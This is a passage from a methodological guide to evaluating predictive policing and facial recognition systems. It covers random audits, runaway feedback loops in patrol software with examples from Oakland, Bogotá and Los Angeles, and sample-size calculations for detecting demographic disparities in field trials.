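Tax agencies can do this because people's financial records still exist months or years later. The US tax agency audits some returns at random, as well as those it considers suspicious. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) used the random audits to study racial disparities in how the agency selects returns.

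A hypothetical example shows what random audits add. Two groups file 100,000 tax returns each, and random audits find serious underreporting in 10% of the returns they check from each group. The agency also audits returns it considers suspicious.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns selected as suspicious | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Selected returns with serious underreporting | 500 | 1,200 |
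| Other selected returns | 500 | 1,800 |
| Share of all underreporters selected | 5% | 12% |
| Share of everyone else selected | 0.6% | 2% |

The random audits provide the denominators for the last two rows, 10,000 underreporters and 90,000 other filers in each group. The agency's selected audits alone show only that 50% of those audited in group A and 40% in group B had underreported. The denominators let the agency calculate that, among people who did not seriously underreport, those in group B were 3.6 times as likely to be audited as those in group A.

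Random checks fail if many people refuse or if auditors can't determine the truth. They can also be inefficient for answering a narrow question. In an experiment with past loans, Mansouri hid some known repayment outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them. Choosing the most informative cases removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's large errors, whereas choosing at random removed 16%. But auditors can use a random sample to answer questions that nobody had in mind when it was drawn, and they don't have to assume a limit on how much the unchecked cases differ from the checked ones.

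Whether a random check is acceptable depends on what it does to people. A hospital could reasonably offer a blood test to a random sample of patients, but not an invasive heart procedure. A court would learn a lot by randomly releasing 100 people it would otherwise have detained. If 40 of them reoffended, the releases would have led to harm to their victims, although the other 60 would have avoided needless time in jail.

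The burden of random police searches would fall almost entirely on innocent people. Suppose 2% of drivers carry illegal drugs. To estimate that share to within half a percentage point, police would need to search about 3,000 drivers at random, and about 2,940 of them would have nothing. Estimating the share in each of two groups with the same precision, in order to compare them, would take about 6,000 searches. For comparison, officers in the West Midlands study carried out about 36,000 searches over several years.

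Such searches would also often be unlawful, since police in Britain and the United States usually need grounds for suspicion. Even with a fair lottery, people who often drive past the checkpoints would be searched most, and if police put the checkpoints where they already patrol, the same neighbourhoods would again face most of the searches.

Checks that don't involve stopping anyone are easier to justify. For live facial recognition, a police force could ask a second officer to compare the two images for a random sample of alerts that led to no action. The officer might not always be able to tell whether the match was correct, but the review would give a better estimate of false alerts than assuming nearly all of those alerts were right.

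### Why the bail methods work badly for patrols

Contraction and extrapolation both require decision-makers to face similar cases. Commanders don't assign areas to officers at random. They may send more experienced officers to the most violent streets, or more officers on nights when they expect trouble. If one officer finds more drugs than another, the reason could be the street, the hour or the way the officer chooses whom to search.

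An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing officers who worked the same area on the same kind of shift. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* uses data that allow such comparisons, since each record describes the driver, the officer and the surroundings. But the data leave out drivers whom officers never noticed.

Extrapolation is also less reliable for police searches than for judges' release decisions. Some New York judges release more than 85% of defendants, so the evaluator has to extend the trend only a short way to reach 100%. The equivalent in policing would be an officer who searches nearly everyone. In the West Midlands, officers averaged about 30 searches each over the whole study, out of the many thousands of people they must have passed. Extending a trend from a fraction of 1% to 100% would be little better than guessing.

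Officers also affect behaviour by their presence. A bail judge usually makes one decision and never sees the defendant again, so Arnold and colleagues could reasonably assume that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. An officer on a street corner may lead a drug dealer to move or go home. Two officers' records could therefore differ because of how much crime they prevented as well as how much they found.

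An offence that goes unseen usually can't be discovered later. Unlike an auditor, who can reopen last year's tax return, an officer can't go back and search someone who walked past last year. The evaluator can still set bounds on the offence rate, but they will often be very wide. If police search 100 of 10,000 passers-by and find drugs on 20, the share of all passers-by with drugs could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.2%. With Γ at 4, the range is about 6% to 50%. The true share could even be below 6%, because officers search people who look suspicious to them, and the odds of carrying drugs may be far less than a quarter as high among everyone else.

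Error rates are even harder to recover for an area that police almost never visit. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies how to evaluate a model for a population with no observed outcomes. Any such evaluation must rely on something learned elsewhere, and there are no local outcomes to check whether it still applies. For patrol software, collecting new evidence is usually a better use of time than correcting the old records in more elaborate ways.

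### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | What has to be true | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rota assigns cases, and the aim is to compare a model with stricter decision-makers | Contraction | Decision-makers face similar cases | Caseloads differ, or the result depends on which lenient judge comes first |
| A rota assigns cases, and some judges release nearly everyone | Extrapolation | The trend continues to 100% | Different curves disagree, or a known fact extrapolates to the wrong value |
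| No rota, but the records include most of what decision-makers knew | Bounds with a limit | Missing cases differ from similar observed cases by no more than the limit | The conclusion changes at a plausible limit |
| Nobody ever acts on some kinds of case | Expert consistency | Experts are right when they agree | Later reports show harm in cases they rejected |
| A registry or survey gives a reliable total | Population constraint | The total applies to the people in the data | A small change in the total greatly changes the result |
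| The outcome can still be found, and checking does little harm | Random checks | Selection is random, and nearly all checks produce an answer | Many people refuse, or many results are unclear |
| Patrols may have missed offences that left no record | Victim surveys where there are victims, and otherwise wide bounds or a field trial | Victims answer accurately, or the trial measures crime without relying on patrols | The result changes when police-generated records are left out |

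## Check whether the system changes the data it learns from

The corrections for missing outcomes start from a fixed set of records. Patrol software keeps adding to the records it learns from, which can make an early error permanent or larger. This feedback loop has four steps:

1. The software ranks areas by their recorded offences.
2. Commanders send more patrols to the areas at the top.
3. Officers discover offences there, but none in the areas they don't visit.
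4. The discoveries go into the records, and the software ranks the areas again.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists this loop among the risks of mapping crime hotspots, especially for offences that officers discover by stopping and searching people.

Patrols can also have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of doubled patrols, drug records rose but burglary records fell, so software using the burglary records would rank the area lower. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) calls a loop reinforcing if it pushes a system further in the direction it is already going, and balancing if it pulls the system back. The same patrols can do both, so an evaluator has to find out which effect is stronger.

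### An urn with two colours of ball

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the reinforcing loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded offence in area A, and each black ball represents one in area B. Every day, the town's only officer goes to the area matching a ball drawn at random, which is then returned to the urn. If the officer discovers an offence, another ball of that colour is added.

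Let *x* be A's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a day's patrol in each area discovers an offence. On any day:

chance of a new record in A = *x* × λ_A

chance of a new record in B = (1 − *x*) × λ_B

If the two areas have equal crime, new records arrive in the same proportion as the old ones, so the patrols don't move towards an even split. The split settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, A's share of patrols will probably settle between 50% and 70%.

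If B has even slightly more crime, its share of the patrols grows on average from any starting point. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, even if the discovery rates are 11% in B and 10% in the other area. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B only 52.4% of them.

The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. The table shows B's average share of patrols, ignoring chance, if each round has 100 patrols and each area starts with 50 records.

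| Rounds completed | Software uses all records | Software uses only the last round's records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |
| 25 | 53% | 92% |
| 50 | 54% | 99% |

If the system uses all records, B would need more than 100 billion rounds to reach 90%, so for areas this similar, the starting records matter far more than the eventual runaway. If it uses only recent records, the runaway takes 25 rounds. PredPol, a widely used patrol program, gives recent crimes more weight and ignores those before a cut-off date, so it falls somewhere between the two columns.

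Discarding old records also makes bad luck more harmful. If patrols go long enough without discovering crime in an area, its last records expire and it gets no more patrols. The software then receives no data that could show the area has crime.

### Discount discoveries where patrols were likely

Ensign and colleagues' correction draws a second ball, and a discovery adds a ball to the urn only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. The chance of a new record is then *x* × λ_A × (1 − *x*) for A and (1 − *x*) × λ_B × *x* for B. Both contain *x* × (1 − *x*), so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however patrols are divided between A and B.

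Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, with the same discovery rates of 10% and 11%. The officer makes 90 discoveries in A and 11 in B, so A looks about eight times as bad as B. The correction keeps 10% of A's discoveries and 90% of B's, which leaves 9 and 9.9 on average, the same ratio as the discovery rates.

Instead of discarding records, an analyst can divide each count by the chance of a patrol, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 11 ÷ 0.1 = 110 for B. But each discovery in B now counts as ten, so one lucky search there can change the ranking. Neither method works if B has no patrols.

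The correction also assumes that a day's patrol finds the same share of offences in both areas. If officers in A find twice the share because they search more readily, the corrected figures will still overstate crime in A by a factor of two.

### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) is the best-known simulation of the loop in a real city. They estimated where Oakland's drug users lived by combining a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey on drug use, then compared the estimate with the city's 2010 drug arrests.

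Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two mostly non-white, low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was similar across these groups.

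Lum and Isaac first assumed that extra patrols would discover no extra crime, so that result involved no feedback, and the racial gap came entirely from the existing records. In a second simulation, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the additions back in. The gap between the algorithm's predictions for targeted places and those for other places kept growing. The 20% was an assumption, and it limits the feedback loop because recorded crime in a targeted place can never rise by more than a fifth.

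The estimate of drug use has weaknesses too. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, notes that the estimate assumes people commit drug offences where they live. Street dealing is probably more concentrated than drug use, so some of the gap between arrests and estimated use could reflect real differences in where drug crime happens. But dealing would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference.

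PredPol's main objection to the Oakland study is that the company doesn't use data on drug offences or arrests, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). The study therefore doesn't show what PredPol did in the cities that bought it, but it is useful to any police force thinking of using drug records because it shows what the algorithm would do with them.

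Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the same Oakland data. The area with the most records started with 609 balls and a randomly chosen area with seven, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use implied 3.69 and 2.36 offences a day in the two areas, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first area, although a split by estimated drug use would have sent it 61% of them. With the correction, its share moved towards 61%. Filtering the data in the same way before giving it to PredPol's algorithm also brought the average close to the right share, although individual runs varied a lot.

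### What happens when residents report crime

Most patrol software uses crimes that residents report, which enter the records whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and solve for the share at which the urn settles. The table shows the results of their formula when reports and discoveries are weighted equally.

| Discovery rates in A and B | B's share of crime | B's patrols, discoveries only | B's patrols, with reports |
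|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% |

Residents' reports remove most of the distortion in these examples. The formula assumes that residents of both areas report the same share of crimes.

Akpinar and colleagues tested how differences in crime reporting affect predictive policing, using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33%. They simulated six years of crime to match the survey, trained a model similar to PredPol's only on the reported crimes, and had it choose 50 hotspots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. They repeated this 50 times.

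Usaquén had the highest share of residents who had been victims of crime, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate. On average, the model gave Usaquén only 20.4% of the hotspots it should have had, and gave Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, 126.1%. To see why, suppose a square in Usaquén has 100 crimes and one in Kennedy has 50. Police will hear of about 13 in Usaquén and 14 in Kennedy, so the square with half the crime ranks higher. In the simulation, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hotspot.

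Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate roughly corrected the number of hotspots in most districts, but the hotspots were often in the wrong squares, because a low reporting rate leaves few reports to distinguish one square from another. A simple moving average of past crimes had the same problems as the more complicated model, so choosing different software wouldn't have helped.

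The simulation included no arrests and no effect of patrols on crime or reporting, so it shows bias without a feedback loop. The bias didn't consistently favour richer districts. The model would have left Usaquén, one of the wealthiest in the city, with too few patrols.

### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) tested for bias with real patrols, analysing a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, and the journal version discloses that they were also directors.

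Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm and a police analyst each prepared a map, and the officers got one of the two at random, without knowing which it was. Both maps were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The table counts arrests for all offences. The researchers adjusted the algorithm's figures for North Hollywood because it had fewer days there.

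| Division and map | Black | Latino | White | Total | In the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill, analyst | 117 (12%) | 700 (69%) | 199 (20%) | 1,016 | 33 |
| Foothill, algorithm | 118 (11%) | 756 (69%) | 218 (20%) | 1,092 | 61 |
| North Hollywood, analyst | 241 (15%) | 927 (57%) | 446 (28%) | 1,614 | 34 |
| North Hollywood, algorithm | 228 (15%) | 880 (57%) | 423 (28%) | 1,531 | 57 |
| Southwest, analyst | 1,887 (66%) | 843 (30%) | 110 (4%) | 2,840 | 102 |
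| Southwest, algorithm | 1,818 (67%) | 811 (30%) | 73 (3%) | 2,702 | 208 |

The ethnic make-up of the people arrested was almost the same under both maps, and the differences were not statistically significant. But only 3% of arrests on the analyst's days, and 6% on the algorithm's, took place inside the boxes, so the division totals mostly count arrests that the maps were unlikely to affect.

Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled under the algorithm, from 169 to 326. Arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182, of Latino people from 67 to 112, and of White people from 20 to 32. After allowing for differences between divisions, the researchers found no significant change in the ethnic make-up of those arrested, though with so few arrests the trial could have missed a moderate change. They attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's success in finding places with more crime. Arrests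 per recorded crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions, and lower under the algorithm in Foothill (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm didn't greatly change who was arrested across a division, but it can't show whether either map was fair. Suppose a group commits 30% of the offences in a division but accounts for 60% of arrests under both maps. The trial would show no difference, although police arrest the group at twice the rate its offending would predict. Detecting that would have required a measure of offending that didn't come from the police. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't determine whether the arrests themselves were biased.

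The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop. The maps alternated at random from day to day within the same division, so a crime recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's next map as well as the algorithm's, and any loop would have affected both. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial didn't examine where patrols concentrate after long use.

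At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, overstates this result by describing the 7.4% as a statistically significant reduction compared with the analysts' maps.

### Looking for a loop in a real city

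A feedback loop in a simulation follows from the simulation's assumptions. To show that one occurred in a city, an evaluator needs evidence that officers followed the software, that they recorded more offences as a result, that those offences were added to the software's data, and that its rankings then changed. According to a report archived by the AI Incident Database, few independent studies of this kind exist because vendors have not published their raw data.

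*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides some of this evidence from a large, unnamed American jurisdiction. In November 2019, PredPol added two types of burglary to the crimes it used there, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places when officers were told to patrol them and when they weren't.

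| Type of record | Effect of sending officers to a box |
|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | About 3 fewer per 1,000 boxes, a fall of nearly 30% |
| Calls about shots fired | About 0.5 more per 1,000 boxes |
| Traffic incidents | More, but the evidence is weak |

PredPol used both serious crimes and calls about shots fired to choose its boxes. Patrols reduced serious crimes by more than they increased calls about shots fired, so the loop in this city would have been mainly balancing if all records had equal weight. It would probably have been reinforcing if PredPol had used traffic offences. Jabri likewise concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the software.

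Akpinar and colleagues warn that a balancing loop can lead the software to move officers away from places where they are preventing crime, because successful patrols lower reported crime. A balancing loop also does not guarantee equal treatment. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violence fell for White people but not for Black people.

Jabri had no data on where officers went and inferred their presence from its effects. The study also doesn't measure how much the later rankings changed.

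### Retraining when only some outcomes are visible

Patrols affect both how much crime occurs and how much of it police see. Recent theory covers both effects together, with loans as its main example. Performative prediction studies models that change the population they make predictions about, as when a lender's decisions raise or lower people's credit scores. Earlier work showed that if the population reacts only mildly to each new model, repeated retraining leads to a stable model, meaning one that best fits the population that results from its use. That result assumes the lender learns whether every applicant would have repaid.

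*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender that sees whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. The paper proves that retraining on the accepted applicants can lead to a model as far from the stable one as the range of permitted models allows, even if the population doesn't react to the model at all.

Their proof uses two types of applicant, 90% and 10% of the total, and every applicant would repay. The model is so simple that raising one type's score lowers the other's. With complete data, the best permitted model scores them equally. But if the lender starts by accepting only the smaller type, it sees only that type repay, and retraining pushes that type's score to the maximum and the other's to the minimum. The example is contrived, since most real models could give everyone a high score. It shows that retraining has no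 general guarantee, but gives little indication of how large the error is in practice.

The same thing can happen with police patrols. If every patrol goes to area B, patrols discover crime only in B, and the software's map fits its data perfectly. An evaluator should therefore not take a stable map as a sign that the software has found where crime is.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the data and train the model against the worst case within a plausible range of repayment rates, which they calculate from similar applicants whom the lender accepted. Of the methods they tried in a simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this one came closest to a model trained on everyone's outcomes. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did hardly any better than retraining on accepted applicants alone. Calculating the range requires a limit on how quickly repayment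 changes between similar applicants, and that limit can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random. A police force could do something similar by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places.

### Tests an evaluator can run

For every patrol, the police should record the place, the hours and the reason for choosing that place, such as the software's ranking, a call, a commander's decision or a random choice. They should also save the ranking and the probability that the software would send a patrol there, since the correction for discoveries requires that probability. For every offence, they should record whether a resident reported it or an officer discovered it.

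The evaluator can use these logs to repeat the earlier comparison of residents' calls with officers' discoveries for the areas the software ranks highest. If those areas account for a growing share of drug discoveries but not of calls about drugs, a feedback loop is the likely reason.

Camera sites need a log too, even if no software chooses them. The Metropolitan Police picked Croydon partly because earlier deployments there had gone well, so past alerts and arrests can lead to more scanning of the same people.

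The force can patrol some randomly chosen areas without the software, while still answering calls there. If recorded discoveries of crime rise only where officers follow the software, the patrols are probably causing the rise.

Another option is to reserve a small share of patrol hours for randomly chosen places. Suppose the software rates area A as three times as risky as area B for drug offences. In 200 of these hours in each area, officers discover 12 offences in A and 10 in B. The ratio is 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 3, so even this small sample casts doubt on the software's rating, provided that officers search equally hard in both areas.

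The evaluator can train one copy of the software on all records and another only on residents' reports, leaving out offences that officers discovered, then compare the two maps. If half of the top 20 areas change, discovered offences strongly influence where patrols go. Some records labelled as residents' reports may come from officers, because officers who hear gunfire may call it in themselves.

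Crime reports can also be skewed, as in Bogotá. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern can help an evaluator decide where to survey victims, but it doesn't show how much crime is missing from the reports.

**Simulation before launch.** A simulation needs to count the crimes people commit separately from the crimes police record. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which models crime policy in Bolivia, keeps these counts separate, so greater trust in the police can raise reports without any rise in crime. A method from She et al. runs each design many times under different assumptions about its surroundings, then ranks the design choices and assumptions by their effect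 on fairness. The aim is to find what matters most, since nobody can forecast exactly how a city will respond.

Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore shows why the comparison should include the method that police already use. Over 300 simulated days, both PredPol's algorithm and ordinary hotspot mapping developed feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm had the smaller average racial gap in patrols in five of eight settings, but its bias grew faster. In some settings, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result.

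Two assumptions limit what Baltimore could learn from these results. The simulation treats police records as the true pattern of crime, so it can't detect a skew already in those records. It also gives a single officer a 50% chance of detecting each crime in a neighbourhood, which is probably far too high for burglary and would exaggerate the feedback loop. An evaluator should rerun such a simulation with much lower detection rates.

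Starting a simulation from deliberately wrong records is also useful. The evaluator can give two areas equal crime, assign 80% of the past records to one of them, and run the software for several simulated years. If the patrols don't move towards an even split, the software can't correct a bad start, and the force should change its inputs or add random patrols before using it.

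## Run a trial in the place of use

A field trial runs the system in the place and conditions in which it will be used, so it shows what officers, offenders and residents do there. A simulation of patrols depends on what its designers assume about these people. A trial's results may not hold elsewhere, however. Essex Police told the Data Ethics Committee that copying other forces' trials might not suit them, because populations vary from county to county.

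### Decide what the trial has to answer

*From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (Yeung and Li, 2025) reviews live facial recognition trials by European police. It separates functional performance, such as how well the software recognises faces in a crowd, from operational effectiveness, which is whether the software helps achieve something useful. For example, software that recognises every wanted person is of little use if officers then lose those people in the crowd.

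Yeung and Li argue that before a trial starts, its organisers should state its purpose, the data they will use as evidence and the criteria for success. Otherwise they can pick whichever result looks best. According to Computer Weekly, Yeung and Li observed that the stated goal of the London trials was to detect wanted people, but that the police have also claimed benefits such as deterring crime.

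An evaluator could ask, "Over three months, do cameras on this high street increase arrests of people wanted for violence by at least 10%, compared with the same number of officers working without cameras?" This question specifies the place, period, outcome, comparison and smallest effect that would matter. The evaluator also needs an equally precise question about harm, such as whether the cameras increase the number of people officers stop by mistake.

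The comparison is easy to get wrong. Wilding (2026) reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that a police witness told the High Court an arrest by traditional methods costs 53.9% more than one using facial recognition. The figure was based on officer hours and left out the cost of the technology. It also ignored the type of offence, so the comparison could be between a burglary investigation and a quick arrest for shoplifting.

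Police would have caught some of these people without the cameras. To find out how many, a force could take 2,000 people wanted for minor offences and put a random half of them on the watchlist. Suppose that after three months, police have arrested 300 of the people on the list and 280 of the others. The cameras' logs might show 60 arrests, but using the cameras would have led to only about 20 additional arrests.

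### Choose what to randomise

Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in everything except the system. The evaluator can assign people, days or places.

| Unit | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | A model screens half of welfare applications and caseworkers screen the rest | Many units, so small effects are easier to detect | Impossible if everyone passes the same camera |
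| Day | A coin toss decides which of two Saturdays has cameras | Compares the same street with itself | Effects can last into the days without cameras |
| Place | Ten of 20 similar stations get cameras | Can show lasting effects, including on people who start to stay away | Few units, and places differ a lot |

Police forces have run randomised trials of other technology, such as body-worn cameras. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites two. In one, officers were about half as likely to use force on shifts with cameras. In the other, in London, teams with cameras received 33% fewer allegations per officer. If officers who learn to stay calm on camera also stay calm on shifts without one, a trial that randomises shifts will understate the effect. Randomising teams reduces that problem, but a force has far fewer teams than shifts. A systematic review found that the effects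 of body-worn cameras vary between studies, so even a well-designed trial in one city may not predict the effect in another.

Trials that randomise places often provide less information than their number of observations suggests. Suppose ten stations have cameras for ten days, and ten others are observed for the same ten days without them. That gives 200 station-days, but days at the same station resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the evaluator should divide 200 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the trial provides only as much information as about 54 independent station-days. Adding stations would increase that number much more than adding days.

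With a staggered introduction, every place eventually gets the system, but in random order. Suppose four towns get cameras in March and four similar ones wait until June. If robberies fall by 10% in the towns with cameras and by 4% in the others, the estimated effect is a fall of about 6%, because the other 4% would probably have happened anyway. This design suits a government that has already decided to expand a system. Woodward reports in *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software* that the British government plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Unless all the new vans arrive together, a lottery for the order of delivery would cost almost nothing. But the comparison ends once the last town has the system, so it would miss harms that take years to develop.

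### Silent running and volunteers

In silent running, the system scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores. Reviewers should later check a sample of flagged and unflagged cases to see where the system was right. They shouldn't know which cases were flagged, because a reviewer who knows about a flag may look harder for a reason to agree with it. Silent running can show how often the system flags each group under local conditions, but not how officers respond to an alert or whether residents change their behaviour.

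A camera still scans everyone during a silent run, so the method avoids wrongful stops but not surveillance. The police may also have to let a dangerous suspect walk past. They could agree beforehand on a short list of offences for which officers would always respond, and report those alerts separately.

Seeded volunteers are people whose identity the evaluator knows and who pass through the system along with everyone else. They are the best way to measure misses. The Cambridge test used them and found an identification rate of about half. An evaluator needs about 390 independent passes in each group to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 60% by the usual statistical standards. Volunteers are less useful for measuring false alerts, which are much rarer than misses. The 188 actors in the Cambridge test produced only six misidentifications, too few to compare groups precisely.

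German police used volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, with 312 in the first phase and 201 in the second. Unlike the British trials, the German one compared software from three manufacturers. According to Yeung and Li, each volunteer got a €25 gift card, and Apple watches went to a few of those who passed by most often. The prizes would have produced plenty of data, but they also encouraged a few regular commuters to supply a large share of it.

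A trial with only a few volunteers can prove little. In Nice in 2019, only eight people supplied photographs for the test of identity checks, including one in disguise and one whose picture was 40 years old. The city's report called the trial a success. Even if the software had recognised all eight, its miss rate for such people could still have been as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

### Measure outcomes that the system doesn't produce

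Alerts and arrests after alerts are products of the system. They rise when a force scans more people, whether or not anyone is safer. A trial therefore needs outcomes from elsewhere, and it should collect them in the same way in places with and without the system:

- **Victim surveys** include crimes that nobody reported, but they need large samples to detect a change in one neighbourhood.
- **Emergency calls** are quick and cheap to count. They can rise because residents trust the police more.
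- **Complaints** can reveal mistreatment that officers didn't record. They miss people who don't know how to complain, or who never learn that software led the police to them.
- **Interviews with people whom officers stopped** can show how long a stop lasted and how it affected them.
- **Counts of passers-by** can show whether people avoid the area, provided that the counting method doesn't identify them.

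Expected benefits need checking as well as harms. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial which found that a tool for drafting police reports from body-worn camera audio did not change how long reports took to complete. They also describe a system that two American police departments used routinely to analyse such audio, although nobody had assessed its accuracy. Forces across Britain have used Mustafa and Husain's own knife-identification software, but the deployment record does not show how accurate it is in the field.

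### Did the Essex cameras reduce crime?

The University of Cambridge researchers who measured the accuracy of Essex's cameras also examined whether deployments affected crime. Biometric Update reports that they did the research between January and June 2025. Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against the technology, reports that the study found "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after deployments.

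That result could mean that the cameras don't deter crime, or that the study had too little data to detect an effect. Woodward writes that the researchers analysed more than 40 deployments between August 2024 and February 2025, which led to 48 arrests. Suppose a study of crime used 40 deployments, and each area normally had five recorded crimes on a comparable day. If the cameras had no effect, the evaluator would expect about 200 crimes on the days with cameras and about 200 on the same number of days without them. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if crime fell by about a quarter. With ten comparison days per deployment, it could detect a fall of about a fifth. Detecting a 10% fall with one comparison day per deployment would take about 300 deployments.

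A fall of a quarter would be remarkable for a van that stays for a few hours and leads to about one arrest. The finding is therefore good evidence against a large effect on crime, but weak evidence against a modest one. It also doesn't show that the cameras fail to find wanted people, which is their main purpose.

The choice of days matters as much as their number. If commanders send the van after an unusually bad week, crime will probably fall the following week with or without cameras. If they send it when they expect trouble, such as on a busy bank holiday, the cameras may appear to increase crime. A force could avoid both problems by listing twice as many suitable dates as it needs and choosing half at random.

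Results from Croydon are also unclear. Wilding reports that the Metropolitan Police recorded a 12% fall in some crimes in Fairfield ward, where they had put cameras on street furniture. But crime rose in one of the areas where the cameras operate, and in three of the six neighbouring wards. Offenders may have moved a few streets away, but crime could also be expected to rise in about half of the neighbouring wards by chance, even if the cameras had no effect there. To distinguish between these explanations, the force would need crime figures from similar town centres without cameras, and from wards too far away for offenders to have moved there.

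### How many false alerts a trial needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system wrongly flags group A more often than group B, and both groups pass the cameras equally often. If the system treats them alike, A's expected share of the false alerts is *p*₀ = 1/2. If A's rate is twice B's, the share is *p*₁ = 2/3. The number of false alerts needed to distinguish between these is

*n* = (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

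The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real twofold difference four times out of five. The result is (0.980 + 0.396)² ÷ 0.0278, or about 68 false alerts.

The next table uses London's rate of 10 false alerts in 3.15 million scans in the year to September 2025.

| True difference between the groups | False alerts needed | Scans needed | Time at that pace |
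|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 194 | 61 million | 19 years |
| 2 times | 68 | 21 million | Nearly 7 years |
| 3 times | 29 | 9 million | 3 years |
| 5 times | 15 | 5 million | 18 months |

At the faster pace of 2026, London would still need about three years to detect a twofold difference. If group A accounted for only a tenth of the scans, it would need about 124 false alerts instead of 68. Pooling results from different forces would help, since British police scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, according to Wilding. At that yearly volume and London's false-alert rate, it would take two and a half years to reach 68 false alerts. But forces use different software, thresholds and watchlists, so a pooled result could hide a problem at one force.

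"No significant difference" may therefore mean only that there were too few events to detect one. Essex Police, explaining its test results, says it is confident that its threshold is equitable, with no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes. But its records could not have provided such evidence for false alerts, because it had recorded only four by February 2026. Even if all four had involved one of two equally exposed groups, a split that uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time, so it would not have been statistically significant.

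The evaluator should report a confidence interval, which shows how large a difference is consistent with the data. If ten false alerts split evenly between two equally exposed groups, the 95% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from about 0.23 to 4.3, so either group's true rate could be four times the other's.

A similar problem arises when a trial has no false alerts. If *n* independent scans produce no false alerts, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that cameras in an immigration enforcement trial at the port of Holyhead scanned about 7,500 faces in November 2025 without a false alert. The true rate could still have been as high as one in 2,500, more than 100 times London's rate. The trial did meet its target of 0.1%, because a system with that error rate would almost certainly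 have raised at least one false alert.

The evaluator can collect more false alerts by running the software silently at a lower threshold. If one group has far more of them, that is a reason to investigate before the software goes live. But the difference may be larger or smaller at the threshold officers use, so this result doesn't measure the harm.

### Decide when to stop

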